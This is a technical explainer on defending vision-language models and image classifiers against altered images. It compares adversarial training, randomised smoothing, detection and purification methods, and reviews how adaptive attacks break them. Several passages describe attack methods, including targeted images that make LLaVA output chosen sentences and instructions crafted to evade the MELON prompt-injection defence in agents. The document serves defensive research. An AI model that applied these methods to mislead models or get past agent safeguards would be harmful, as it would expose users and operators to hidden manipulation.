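Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of one. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the compute of ordinary training.

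It also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The earlier example shows why. Measurement A was strong but noisy, and measurement B was fainter but more reliable. If they vary independently, the best ordinary classifier, A + 40B, is right 98.7 percent of the time, but its accuracy falls to 7.6 percent when an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2. A classifier that ignores B is right 84.1 percent of the time without an attack and 78.8 percent with one. No other weighting does better under this attack, because the attacker can reverse B's average. Ignoring B lowers ordinary accuracy by 14.6 points because B is useful when no one has altered it.

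### How robust are the best classifiers?

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended classifiers by running the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack, on each. The table compares the highest-ranked classifiers with ordinary networks.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet (CNN), ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
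| | WideResNet (CNN), best entry | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 (CNN), ordinary training | 76.5% | 0% |
| | ResNet-50 (CNN), adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| | Swin-L (transformer), best entry | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The newest entries in these tables date from 2024. The best network on CIFAR-10 is a CNN and the best on ImageNet is a transformer, so adversarial training doesn't depend on convolution. Swin-L is much larger than ResNet-50, and its size offsets some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The two ResNet-50 rows are a fairer comparison, and they show a loss of 12.5 points.

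Progress has been slow. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8 percent on CIFAR-10 in 2017, under a weaker attack. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), needed 300 million extra synthetic training images, according to RobustBench's website. The researchers also modeled how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data, and they predict that it will rise slowly and then level off at about 90 percent. In a small test, they estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. So 100 percent is not a sensible goal for 32-by-32-pixel pictures at this budget.

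Training a network against one kind of change can also make it worse at handling another. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4 percent right, and the three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Fog is an unusually bad case, though, and adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of corruption.

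### From labels to CLIP's encoder

A VLM's image encoder has no labels, so developers have to choose what counts as a correct output for an altered picture. If they train CLIP as an ImageNet classifier, it loses its ability to match pictures with new captions. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that this training breaks the alignment between CLIP's image and text vectors.

Mao and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). They kept CLIP's text encoder fixed and used it to turn each ImageNet label into a vector *w*ₖ, from a caption such as "a photo of a dog". They then trained the image encoder *E* to minimise

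−log( exp(cos(*E*(*x* + δ), *w*ᵧ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(*E*(*x* + δ), *w*ₖ)) )

for the worst δ that PGD could find, where *w*ᵧ belongs to the correct label. This is close to CLIP's own training loss, but with the 1,000 ImageNet labels in place of the captions in a batch. The original version used only two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), other researchers later got better results from the same method with ten steps.

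Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with TeCoA. It protects the match between pictures and ImageNet's labels, but may distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also compares vectors by their cosine, which ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every caption's vector, but the second would give a VLM's projector numbers twice as large.

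Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. Write *E*₀ for the original encoder, which stays fixed, and *E* for the copy in training. The task is to

minimise, over the weights of *E*, the average of max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖*E*(*x* + δ) − *E*₀(*x*)‖₂²

The maximum is almost the same as the push-away attack on VLMs. In the earlier example, an attacker moved the encoder's output for a picture from (3, 1) to (5, −1). FARE trains the encoder to keep its output close to (3, 1) for the altered picture as well. The outputs for ordinary pictures also stay close to the original ones, so developers can put the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest.

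Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the new image vector stays close to the original, its cosine similarity with any caption changes little. For example, if the original vector has length 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, the cosine changes by at most 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2 percent of the computing that OpenAI used to train CLIP.

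### Replacing the encoder in a VLM

Schlarmann and colleagues put three encoders, two of them robust, into LLaVA-1.5 and left the projector and the language model unchanged. They trained the robust encoders with a budget of 4/255 and attacked the whole VLM with the same budget. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how well a caption agrees with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | General questions, unaltered | General questions, attacked | Questions about text, unaltered | Questions about text, attacked |
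|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0% | 37.1% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

Only the encoder changed, so much of a VLM's weakness to altered images must come from the encoder. Comparisons between whole models could not establish this. But scores on attacked images are still only about half those on unaltered images, or lower. The VLM also got worse at reading. With the original encoder it correctly answered 37.1 percent of questions about text in ordinary pictures, and with FARE it answered 27.6 percent. Robust training teaches an encoder to ignore faint features, and many of these depend on fine detail, as small letters do.

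Schlarmann and colleagues write that the new encoder makes hidden attacks on a VLM's users impossible, but this holds only within the tested budget. *Double Visual Defense* reports attacks meant to make LLaVA write six chosen sentences, using ten pictures for each. With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on the original encoder and never on TeCoA or FARE. With 16/255, the budget used in the recent transfer studies on commercial models, it succeeded 26.7 percent of the time on TeCoA and 65.0 percent on FARE.

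TeCoA's lower figure may have the same cause as its weaker captions. Even at 4/255, where every attack failed, its captions scored only 65.2, compared with 80.4 for FARE. The researchers suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA relies less on the picture, which makes it harder to mislead but also less useful.

### Adversarial training from the start

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune an already trained encoder on a fairly small dataset to make it more robust. Two studies from early 2025 instead used encoders trained on adversarial examples throughout their pretraining on web images.

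*Double Visual Defense* trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on altered pictures from a collection of about a billion. To save computing, training started with small pictures and two steps of the PGD attack, then moved to larger pictures and up to four steps. The final model took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The paper also built a LLaVA model on this encoder and, in one version, used altered pictures while teaching it to follow instructions. In that stage, the attack alters each picture to make the next word of the correct answer less likely, and training then raises that word's probability.

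In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead used existing encoders, which other researchers had trained first on altered web pictures with captions and then on altered ImageNet pictures with labels. Malik's team retrained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with the unfamiliar vectors these encoders produce.

In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan) added encoders that had skipped the ImageNet stage. The table shows scores from all three studies under attacks with a budget of 8/255. L, H and G are encoder sizes, from smallest to largest.

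| Study | Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions about text, unaltered | Questions about text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Visual Defense* | Original CLIP (L) | 121.7 | 2.6 | 37.0% | 0% |
| | FARE (L) | 106.8 | 30.4 | 26.2% | 4.2% |
| | ΔCLIP (H) | 120.1 | 76.4 | 42.7% | 17.7% |
| | ΔCLIP (H), altered pictures in both stages | 108.6 | 81.3 | 38.2% | 22.5% |
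| *Robust-LLaVA* | Original CLIP (L) | 126.5 | 2.4 | 44.1% | 0% |
| | FARE (L) | 117.3 | 18.0 | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| | Web pictures, then ImageNet (G) | 110.4 | 47.1 | 24.3% | 10.2% |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026 | Original CLIP (L) | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| | FARE (L) | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| | Web pictures, then ImageNet (H) | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| | Web pictures only (L) | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
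| | Web pictures only (H) | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

Each study used its own sample of pictures and its own attack settings. FARE scored 30.4 under attack in one study and about 18 in the other two, so ΔCLIP's 76.4 doesn't prove that it beats the encoders from 2026.

ΔCLIP seems to perform at least as well as the original CLIP in ordinary use, and it reads text better, but it is a larger encoder and takes larger pictures. With pictures of the same size, the original CLIP answered 46.1 percent of the text questions, slightly more than ΔCLIP's 45.1 percent. The 2026 study offers a cleaner comparison because its smaller web-trained encoder is the same size as the original CLIP. That encoder scored only 1 point lower than the original on captions and 4 points lower on text questions. Under attack, it scored 53.1 on captions, compared with 1.6 for the original.

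In that study, the ImageNet stage made the H encoder worse at reading text. The H encoder that went through it answered 21.0 percent of text questions on unaltered pictures, compared with 42.3 percent for the one that skipped it. Training an encoder to choose among 1,000 object labels does little to make it preserve lettering, which probably also explains the poor reading scores in *Robust-LLaVA*.

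Robust training also protects some kinds of pictures better than others. In *Double Visual Defense*, ΔCLIP labelled 88.0 percent of car photographs correctly under attack with a budget of 4/255, but only 5.0 percent of satellite pictures. Even when the satellite pictures were unaltered, it labelled only 37.8 percent correctly.

### Why the encoder has to come first

Adversarial training works well on encoders, but two attempts to skip that step and train the finished VLM on altered pictures failed. Malik and colleagues trained the projector and the language model this way, with the original CLIP as the encoder. The average caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under their strongest attack was zero. *Double Visual Defense* had also reported that this approach produced an unusable model.

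One likely reason is that the original encoder turns an altered picture into vectors for something else. If an altered picture of a dog produces the vectors of a lamp, the language model can learn to answer "dog" only by unlearning what those vectors mean.

With an already robust encoder, the same training raised the average caption score under the strongest attack from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions from 25.9 to 30.2 percent. These gains are small next to those from the encoder itself, but the caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 96.1 to 92.1. When Malik and colleagues let the encoder change during this stage, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1, so they recommend keeping the encoder frozen.

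### Newer methods and remaining gaps

Researchers have also continued to work on fine-tuning, which takes less compute than the large training runs. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the ideas behind TeCoA and FARE. They train the encoder to keep its output on an altered picture close to the original encoder's output on the clean one, and also close to a full caption of the picture and far from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. A caption such as "a crane is lifting a large piece of concrete" has more detail to preserve than the label "crane". They report better robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods on classification, captioning and question answering, but their main comparison uses a budget of only 2/255.

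*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) also limits how far the encoder's output may drift, but sets each picture's limit according to how CLIP's text encoder responds.

None of these methods is guaranteed to resist changes it was not trained on. Malik and colleagues ran a targeted attack for 10,000 steps and found that FARE mostly failed at a budget of 8/255. In *Double Visual Defense*, a 5,000-step attack against FARE at the same budget succeeded only once in 60 attempts. The two tests used different target texts and versions of FARE, but the gap suggests that running an attack for more steps can make it much more successful.

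*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on naturally difficult pictures, and the robust versions did worse than the ordinary one in most cases. A developer who expects bad weather or odd viewpoints more often than attacks may therefore be better off with the ordinary encoder.

Robust encoders seem to help somewhat against image jailbreaks. Malik and colleagues found that theirs reduced toxic replies at every attack strength they tried, without being trained on jailbreaks. However, users attempting a jailbreak needn't keep their changes to the image within a limit such as 8/255.

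Typographic attacks also remain an open problem, since a VLM with a better encoder can also read an attacker's sentence better. *Double Visual Defense* reports that, at a budget of 16/255, adversarial images made against its most robust models seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing, although the search was not instructed to draw letters. Apparently, once faint noise stopped working, writing the words was one of the more effective changes left. The paper suggests training on images with misleading text but does not test this.

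### Randomised smoothing

An adversarially trained network may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for classifiers by giving a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact guarantee in 2019.

The defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*_B the probability for the runner-up. The winning label then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

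*R* = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. It is about 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1.

The guarantee holds because an attacker can shift the centre of the noise but can't remove it. The noisy copies of the altered picture still overlap heavily with those of the original, so their labels can't all change at once. In the worst case, a change of length *r* lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) by *r*/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) by the same amount.

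Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could at worst reduce the winning label's share from 90 to 61 percent, so that label would still win, but a change of length 0.64 could produce a tie.

A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 16 steps out of 255 to any 100 colour values. But changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture by 8/255 gives a length of

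(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

That is 19 times the certified radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers a change of less than half a step per value. The certificate can't rule out a successful attack of length 12.2, though such an attack might still fail.

Taking more samples doesn't close the gap. The defender has to estimate *p*_A from a limited number of noisy copies and allow for sampling error. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the defender could certify a radius of only about 1.9, with a 0.1 percent chance of error. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with that many copies would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white and would make the picture unrecognisable.

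Small pictures are much easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of only about 1.7, because each picture has just 3,072 values. A certificate can therefore be useful for small pictures but nearly useless for photographs when each value may change by the same amount. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the label may still be wrong.

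### Why free text is harder to certify

Smoothing can also certify a VLM that answers "yes" or "no", or picks one of four options, because these answers function as class labels. For open-ended replies, the method has trouble finding a most common answer.

Suppose a VLM captions 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. The most common caption might be "a man riding a horse" at 12 percent, followed by "a man on a horse" at 9 percent. The formula then gives a radius of 0.04, even though both captions mean the same thing. With longer replies, every copy may produce a different one.

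The defender could group replies by meaning and certify the group. Another model must then judge which replies belong together, so the certificate covers that model's verdict and is subject to its mistakes. Broad groups can also hide important errors. For example, two readings of an invoice that differ in a single digit may be grouped as the same answer.

The noisy copies can instead vote on one token at a time, with each winning token added to every copy's reply before the next vote. The certified radius for the whole reply is then the smallest radius at any position, so one close vote, even between "a" and "the", can bring it near zero. A reply of 100 tokens with 1,000 noisy copies needs 100,000 token predictions. The chances of error also add up, so a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate in each vote can become a chance of up to 10 percent for the whole reply.

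Even a successful certificate would apply only to one picture and one question. If the picture already contained a written instruction that the model follows, the certificate would guarantee only that faint noise won't stop the model from following it.

### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

An encoder's training evidently affects its resistance to altered images much more than its size does. Size alone helps very little. In *Double Visual Defense*, the large original CLIP model scored 0 percent under attack on all 15 datasets. Size helps a little when combined with adversarial training. In the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, going from the L to the H encoder raised the caption score under attack from 53.1 to 57.2. Replacing FARE with an encoder of the same size trained on altered web pictures raised it from 17.9 to 53.1.

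Longer reasoning is a different kind of defence that doesn't require changing the model's weights. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in January 2025 that attacks on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini often succeeded less as the models used more computation per answer. In many tests the success rate approached zero, but there were important exceptions. Later that year, other researchers found that more reasoning can make a model less safe if attackers can see or influence the reasoning text, because a longer text has more chances to include something harmful.

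For images, the benefit of longer reasoning probably depends on the type of attack. If a photograph contains a written instruction, a model that reasons for longer has more chances to recognize that the instruction didn't come from the user. If faint noise has replaced the vectors for a dog with those for a lamp, the language model receives little evidence of the dog, and more reasoning won't recover the lost information. A result McDonald and colleagues reported in late 2025 fits this view. Extra reasoning added little to an open VLM's robustness until they made its vision encoder robust, after which it helped considerably.

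## Can altered images be detected or cleaned, and how should such defences be tested?

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, which a company that rents a VLM usually can't do. The company can still check each picture for signs of an attack, or clean the picture before the model receives it. Many such defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them, so tests should include attacks of that kind.

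### Comparing a picture with a simpler copy

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run a classifier on both a picture and a simplified copy. A photograph of a road sign still shows the same sign in fewer colours, so the two answers should agree. If faint noise caused the first answer, simplifying the picture may remove the noise and change the answer.

Each colour value normally has 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Keeping only the top 3 bits leaves 8 levels, so every value in a band 32 levels wide becomes the same number. A value of 100 lies in the band from 96 to 127 and becomes 96. If an attacker raises it by 8, to 108, it still becomes 96. But the same change raises a value of 122 to 130, which is in the next band and becomes 128. Only values in the top 8 levels of a band cross into the next one, which is a quarter of all values if they are spread evenly.

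To compare the two answers, the detector adds up the differences in probability over all labels:

*d*(*x*) = Σᵢ | *p*ᵢ(*x*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*(*x*)) |

where *s* is the squeezing step. Suppose an altered sign gets probabilities of 0.90 for "speed limit 100", 0.08 for "no vehicles" and 0.02 for a third label, and its squeezed copy gets 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. Then *d* is 0.70 + 0.67 + 0.03 = 1.40, out of a possible 2. An unaltered sign might score 0.04. The defender sets a threshold from ordinary pictures, for example one that only 5 percent of them exceed.

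Xu, Evans and Qi built a detector that combines colour reduction with methods that blur the picture slightly. It caught 98.2 percent of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 85.9 percent on ImageNet when the attackers didn't know about it.

Squeezing removes less of the attack than it seems to. Three quarters of the shifted values stay in their band, but the others jump by a full 32 levels, so the average shift is still 8 and the noise keeps its full expected effect on a linear score. Squeezing probably works because it changes many values by more than the attack did, which can easily push a picture back if it has only just crossed into the wrong class. A picture altered to get the wrong label with high confidence is more likely to keep that label.

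An attacker who knows about the squeezing can also choose which values to change. With a budget of 8, they can push a value up a band if it is near the top of its band, or down a band if it is near the bottom. For about a quarter of the values, a jump is possible in the direction that helps the attack. In a 224 by 224 picture that is some 37,600 values, each of which changes by 32 in the squeezed copy. To get past the detector, the attacker needs both copies to receive the same wrong label *t*:

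minimise *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), *t*) + *L*(*F*(*s*(*x* + δ)), *t*)

If both probabilities are high, *d* is small and the detector raises no alarm. *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed that small changes to a picture could fool the classifier and still get past the feature-squeezing detector.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation changes the classifier instead of adding a check. According to slides by 三井物産セキュアディレクション, training a second network on a first network's output probabilities should smooth the boundaries between classes, so that a slight change to the input has less effect on the output.

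Carlini and Wagner defeated it by working with the class scores, because the probabilities had stopped giving a usable gradient. A setting called temperature, *T*, explains why this happened:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*Z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*Z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the developer trains with *T* = 100. To give a label 99 percent against a single rival, the network needs a lead of about 460 points, because the softmax divides every score by 100. When the developer sets *T* back to 1 after training, the lead stays at 460, so the rival's probability falls to about 10 to the power of −200. 32-bit arithmetic can't store a positive number below roughly 10 to the power of −45, so the computer records zero, and the gradient is zero too. The boundary between the classes may still be as close to the picture as before, and an attacker can find it by dividing the scores by 100 again or by leaving out the softmax.

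### How the Japanese list changed

In November 2025, a presentation to a panel of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) listed distillation alongside adversarial training as a defence. The appendix that the ministry published in March 2026 replaced distillation with the colour-level comparison. Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation was nine years old by then. The appendix doesn't specify the number of colour levels, a threshold or a detection rate.

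The panel's published papers give no reason for the change. The closest they come is the discussion on 21 November, when a member questioned distillation and mentioned feature squeezing. According to the minutes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the panel's chair, Tatsuya Mori of Waseda University, then called feature squeezing relatively effective and easy to implement, but added that researchers generally regard adversarial training as the most effective measure. A ministry official promised only to consider the members' suggestions.

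The panel's December 2025 report, published by 総務省, already included the new pair of measures. The 総務省 minutes of the 5 December meeting record no discussion of defences for image classifiers. The public comments don't settle the matter either. In the list 総務省 published, Fujitsu objected that nobody had yet fully shown whether these older threats are a real danger to generative AI, and an individual worried that the chapter could label artists' protective measures as attacks. A third comment concerned the part on attacks through a single input, which contains both measures, but its author didn't want it published.

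Mori's view of feature squeezing is too favourable if the attacker expects the defence, as He and colleagues had shown, though it is fair otherwise. Attackers may expect it, since they can read the guideline as easily as developers can.

### Compression and purification

Cleaning doesn't require a decision about whether a picture is suspicious, because the defender processes every picture in the same way.

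JPEG compression needs less computation than the other methods. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding step is 20, changing a strength from 41 to 47 has no effect because both round to 40, but changing it to 51 survives because 51 rounds to 60. An attacker who knows the compression setting can therefore concentrate the change in a few patterns and make it large enough to survive. Compression also failed to stop most of the *Shadowcast* poisoning attacks, even though they were not designed to withstand it.

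Diffusion-based purification is much more powerful. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first add random noise to the incoming picture:

*x*ₐ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the result goes to the classifier. With *a* = 0.9 and colour values scaled from −1 to 1, the added noise has a typical size of 0.32, or about 40 steps out of 255, while an attack with a budget of 8 steps shrinks slightly to 7.6. The random noise is about five times as strong at each pixel and should drown out the attack. With more noise, the model would also lose real details and add false ones, which is a serious problem if the picture is an invoice.

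Nie and colleagues reported accuracy of about 70 percent under attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, well above that of most adversarially trained networks at the time. Lee and Kim (2023) reran the test in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* using gradient attacks that averaged over the random noise, and accuracy fell to around 50 percent.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) argues that an attacker can choose changes that make the diffusion model, itself a neural network, "restore" the picture to the wrong class. Kassis and colleagues attribute the earlier good results partly to inaccurate gradients and partly to tests that purified each altered picture only once. If a purified picture fools the classifier 20 percent of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Taking a majority vote over several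 purified copies helped somewhat, but the researchers found an attack that beat the vote too.

### When a defence hides the gradient

Many of these failures have the same cause. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences whose gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples, although such examples still exist close to the original picture. Gradient attacks then fail, so the defence looks strong.

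Rounding colours, for example, makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere, because the rounded value stays the same under almost every tiny change and then jumps. The attacker can run the real rounding step when computing the model's answer, but compute the gradient as if rounding had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is inexact but usually points in a useful direction. If a defence processes the picture randomly, a single run gives a misleading gradient, so the attacker averages over many runs, as with the printed objects that had to work from many angles. If a gradient shrinks to zero inside the network, as with distillation, the attacker rewrites the objective to avoid the step that causes this.

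Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it did not obfuscate gradients, and it held up at the level they had claimed.

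The paper also lists signs that a test has gone wrong. A test is suspect if a single-step attack works better than a many-step one, if a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. It is also suspect if a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or if an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed. The 2025 attack on LLaVA-1.5 showed this last sign, because it did not always succeed at the unlimited budget of 255/255.

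After 2018, researchers knew they had to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 defences they took from leading conferences, most of which had come with an adaptive test by their inventors. Their methods varied. Against one detector that looked for unusual class scores, they picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until its scores matched, so the detector found nothing unusual. They concluded that an adaptive attack has to be designed for the specific defence, so running a standard set of attacks isn't enough.

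### Consistency checks for VLMs

At the panel's third meeting, in October 2025, Mori asked whether defences for image classifiers would also work for VLMs. According to the minutes from 総務省, a speaker from 三井物産セキュアディレクション said they partly would. His example was rounding the model's scores to hinder membership inference, so his answer is weak evidence about defences against altered images.

Feature squeezing is easy to apply when a VLM answers in one word. The detector can compare the probabilities of "stop" and "go" for the original and squeezed images, if the provider reveals them. With longer answers, the detector has to determine whether two texts agree. A model that measures similarity of wording may score "The total is 1,280 euros" and "The total is 7,280 euros" as nearly identical, but score two correct descriptions of a busy street as quite different.

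One way around this is to run the VLM on several copies of the image, each with some pixels randomly changed, and take the majority result. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun et al., 2024) proposes this method, called SmoothVLM, as a defence against computed patches, borrowing the voting from randomised smoothing. Sun and colleagues report that attack success on two VLMs fell to between 0 and 5 percent, and that patches stayed sensitive to random pixel changes even when an adaptive attacker tried to prevent this.

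The vote helps a lot against fragile attacks but very little against robust ones. If a patch still works on 30 percent of the copies and the defender uses 11, the patch wins the vote about 8 percent of the time. If the attacker averages over random pixel changes during the search and gets the patch to work on 70 percent of copies, it wins 92 percent of the time. The test result therefore depends heavily on how long and how well the testers tried to make the patch robust. The defender also has to run the model 11 times per question.

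To detect altered images, MirrorCheck (Fares and colleagues, 2024) has the VLM describe the picture, an image generator draw a new picture from the description, and an image encoder compare the two. If the VLM calls a dog a bedside lamp, the generator draws a lamp, which should look very different from the dog. But attackers can fool image encoders. The transfer attacks on commercial models already alter a picture to make several encoders at once represent it as more similar to the target. An attacker who knows about MirrorCheck can include its encoder among them. The check also does little against jailbreaks, because the VLM may describe the picture correctly and still give a forbidden answer.

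A defender can also reword the question instead of changing the image. "Should I stop or go?" and "Is it safe to drive on?" should get compatible answers. An image computed for only one wording may fail on the other, so conflicting answers can reveal the attack. This check should catch an attack like NVIDIA's traffic light more often than it catches the images by Bailey and colleagues, which work with many prompts. The check is weakest against attacks on the encoder, because the VLM then gives the same wrong answer however the user words the question.

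*JailGuard* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas. It creates several altered versions of the text or picture and measures how much the replies differ, on the theory that these changes disrupt attacks more easily than ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of about 83 percent on image inputs. A plainly written instruction in the picture is hard for all these methods to handle, because it stays legible and keeps its meaning after small changes.

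### What adaptive tests have found since 2025

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 12 language-model defences for *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some defences added warnings or markers to the prompt, while others retrained the model, filtered its input or relied on a secret the attacker shouldn't know. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

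One of the 12 defences, MELON, closely resembles feature squeezing. It runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request and compares the actions. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from a document rather than the user. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker beat MELON 76 percent of the time. When they told it how the defence worked, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the real run, so the two runs no longer matched, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

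*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports a similar set of tests on detectors for altered images, and *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports one on defences for agents.

| Study | Defences tested | Outcome of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors of altered images | Got past all 10 |
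| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 image defences | Broke 6 completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 image defences | Got around all 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 defences for LLM agents | Over 50% success against each |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 LLM defences | Over 90% success against most |

The researchers mostly chose which defences to attack, so the table doesn't show how often defences fail in general. It does show that a good result from a defence's inventors is weak evidence that the defence works, even when they say they tested it adaptively.

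VLM defences have had less of this outside scrutiny. The figures for SmoothVLM, MirrorCheck and JailGuard come from their own developers. The most demanding recent tests are the long gradient attacks of 2025 and 2026 on FARE and other robust encoders, in which the attacker has full access to the model.

CLIPure, a defence from 2025, shows why outside tests would help. It cleans the vector that CLIP computes from a picture, instead of cleaning the pixels. Its inventors report 91.1 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, far above the leading adversarially trained classifier and slightly above the estimated human limit of about 90 percent. CLIPure may be a breakthrough, but until others have attacked it, it seems more likely that the attack used in this test was too weak.

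### What a credible test must state

During the public consultation, Toshiba asked Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) to give the expected effect, side effects (including false alarms) and evidence for each measure. The ministry replied that it had described the effects as far as possible, and that the detailed measures were mainly for prompt injection and denial of service. A developer would still need nearly everything Toshiba asked for to do a colour-level comparison on a vision-language model.

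A test report must first state what the attacker knew. "White-box" is ambiguous, because an attacker may have the VLM's weights but not know that a detector exists. A useful test gives the attacker the weights, the detector, its threshold and every processing step. If the defence depends on a secret, such as a random key, the report should name it and explain why an attacker couldn't learn it or work around it.

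An attack on a detector succeeds only if the model gives the attacker's answer and the detector fails to flag the image, so testers must measure both rates on the same images. They must also report which changes the attacker was allowed to make. A result for faint noise at 8/255 does not show how well a defence handles stickers, written text or jailbreak images made without a limit.

Readers need enough detail to judge whether the attack was a serious attempt, namely the number of steps and restarts, how the gradient passed through rounding or random operations, and how many random runs the attacker averaged over. A curve of the attack's success rate against how much the attacker may change the image is especially helpful, because success should reach 100 percent when the attacker may replace the whole picture, and the attack is broken if it doesn't. Publishing the code and, where possible,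 the weights also helps, because others can then try attacks the inventors didn't think of.

The same table should show how the defence affects ordinary users. Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would block about 50,000 harmless pictures a day and catch at most 100 attacks. For a cleaning method, the table should give the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, measured separately for small print and fine detail, and the extra time per picture.

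A report on a defence's test results must give the number of images tested and the number of attempts per image. If none of 60 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who can retry would need about 20 attempts on average to succeed.

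## What protects an application whose model can still be fooled?

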